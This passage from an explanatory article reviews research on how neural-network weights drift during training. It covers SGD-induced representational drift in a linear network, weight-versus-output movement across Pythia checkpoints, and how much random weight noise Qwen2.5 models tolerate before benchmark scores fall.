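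*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) reproduced both effects in a simple model of the olfactory system. The model is a linear network trained to reproduce its n inputs at the output, with a hidden layer at least as wide as the input. It trains on one fresh example at a time, with weight decay. Rotating all the hidden representations together, and adjusting the output weights to match, leaves the output and the size of the weights unchanged. The best solutions therefore form a manifold connected by rotations.

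SGD fluctuates around this manifold and diffuses along it. Weight decay keeps the network from reproducing its inputs exactly, so individual examples still produce gradients. As with label noise, SGD moves along the manifold only because it is slightly off it, but here the push varies in sign from step to step, so SGD follows a random walk. It does not drift systematically towards flatter solutions, because moving along the manifold only rotates the solution, which leaves the curvature unchanged.

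For independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the rate at which a representation diffuses is

η³α⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − α))

where α is the weight-decay coefficient. Two factors of η come from squaring the step, and the third comes from the variance of the fluctuations. Without weight decay, the network can fit every input exactly, so there is no diffusion. With ten inputs and η and α both at 0.1, a representation takes about 670,000 steps to turn through a typical angle of one radian. With η = 0.005 and α = 0.04, the values in one of their simulations, it would take more than 200 billion.

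This diffusion is much slower than the drift from label noise. Li and colleagues' limiting equation covers about η⁻² steps. Over that many steps, the squared angle here is of order η, so it vanishes as η goes to zero.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov modeled a familiar smell by presenting one input more often than the rest. When this input makes up half of all presentations and n is large, its representation diffuses about 46% as fast as the others. Simulations with more than 10,000 copies of the network closely matched the predicted rates. They expect the main results to carry over to nonlinear networks but didn't test this.

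### Weights and outputs in language models

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared movement in weights with changes in behaviour. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, which for these models lasted 143,000 steps. For each checkpoint, they recorded the logarithm of the probability it gave to each of 10,000 texts. The squared distance between two such lists, after centring, estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, they found these exponents:

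| Parameters | Exponent for weights | Exponent for outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 |

As the interval between steps grew, the weights spread almost like a random walk, while the difference between outputs grew much more slowly. In the smallest model, the outputs at steps 100,000 and 101,000 differed by 0.023 bits per byte of text. If that difference grew in proportion to the interval (an exponent of 1), it would reach 0.23 after 10,000 steps, twice the difference between models trained from different random seeds. With an exponent of 0.15, it would reach only about 0.03.

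Kishino and colleagues suggest that many different weight settings give the same outputs, partly because swapping hidden units doesn't change the function. Gradual movement is unlikely to happen through swaps, since the weight settings they connect are separate and usually far apart. It more plausibly happens through continuous changes that preserve the outputs, such as rescaling one layer and compensating in the next.

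Flat directions alone can't explain the gap in exponents. If the weights diffused freely in every direction and the outputs depended on them roughly linearly, the output changes might be tiny but would still grow with an exponent of 1. A lower exponent means that movement in the directions that affect the outputs tends to reverse itself. This is consistent with the weights being pulled back in some directions and moving freely in others.

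But the outputs may not be as confined as an exponent of 0.2 suggests. If settled fluctuations accounted for 93% of the squared output difference after 1,000 steps and ordinary diffusion for the other 7%, the total would be 1.6 times as large after 10,000 steps, the same as under a power law with exponent 0.2. After 100,000 steps, it would be about eight times as large as at 1,000 steps, compared with 2.5 times under the power law. These two patterns are hard to distinguish using eleven checkpoints, each 1,000 steps apart. The exponent for outputs also rises with model size, which Kishino and colleagues don't explain.

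The theory of solution manifolds applies to these models only by analogy. None of the models in the study had an average loss below about 0.71 bits per byte on the test texts, which closely resemble the training data. A model that interpolated those texts would have a loss of zero. Language-model pretraining rarely gets close to zero loss because the same opening words can continue in many ways, and this variety also keeps the gradients noisy. Pythia was also trained with Adam, whose drift differs from that of plain SGD.

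### How much movement can a language model tolerate?

Researchers can also look for directions that barely change behaviour by deliberately moving the weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to every weight of trained models and measured their benchmark scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 left scores in mathematics, coding, safety and general knowledge essentially unchanged. With more noise, the coding score fell from its original 0.88 to 0.80 at a standard deviation of 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

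The paper calls the region of nearly constant scores a basin. It gives the basin's size as a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight, or a distance of about 251 across seven billion weights. The base model and its instruction-tuned version are only about 26 apart.

However, the direction of a move matters far more than its distance. When Chen, Wei and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction, scores collapsed at the smallest distance they tried. Random noise of total length 251 moves the weights by only about 0.003 along any direction chosen in advance, so it is a weak test of the sharp ones. In the quadratic approximation at a minimum, such noise raises the loss by about 0.0000045 times the Hessian trace, while a move of the same length along the sharpest direction raises it by about 31,500 times the sharpness.

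Training can also move a model's weights further than random noise can without destroying the model. The paper states that all the common fine-tuning runs it measured stayed inside the basin, but one of them, a model that DeepSeek trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ended 359 away from its starting point, beyond the 251 given for the basin.

The floor of such a basin is not a solution manifold. The benchmark marks each answer right or wrong, so a score can stay constant while the underlying probabilities change. When the researchers measured likelihood instead, performance changed smoothly with distance. The wording of answers also often changed inside the basin while the final answer stayed correct. The models had not reached a minimum of the loss either, since further training could still lower it.

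Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-32B's basin was nearly twice as wide as Qwen2.5-7B's, while Qwen2.5-0.5B had no clear basin. In a separate pretraining run, the basin of a 127-million-parameter model gradually widened. Chen, Wei and colleagues connect this widening with the theory that SGD noise favours flat minima. However, the run used an Adam-type optimiser and was not compared with a run without gradient noise, so the widening could have another cause.
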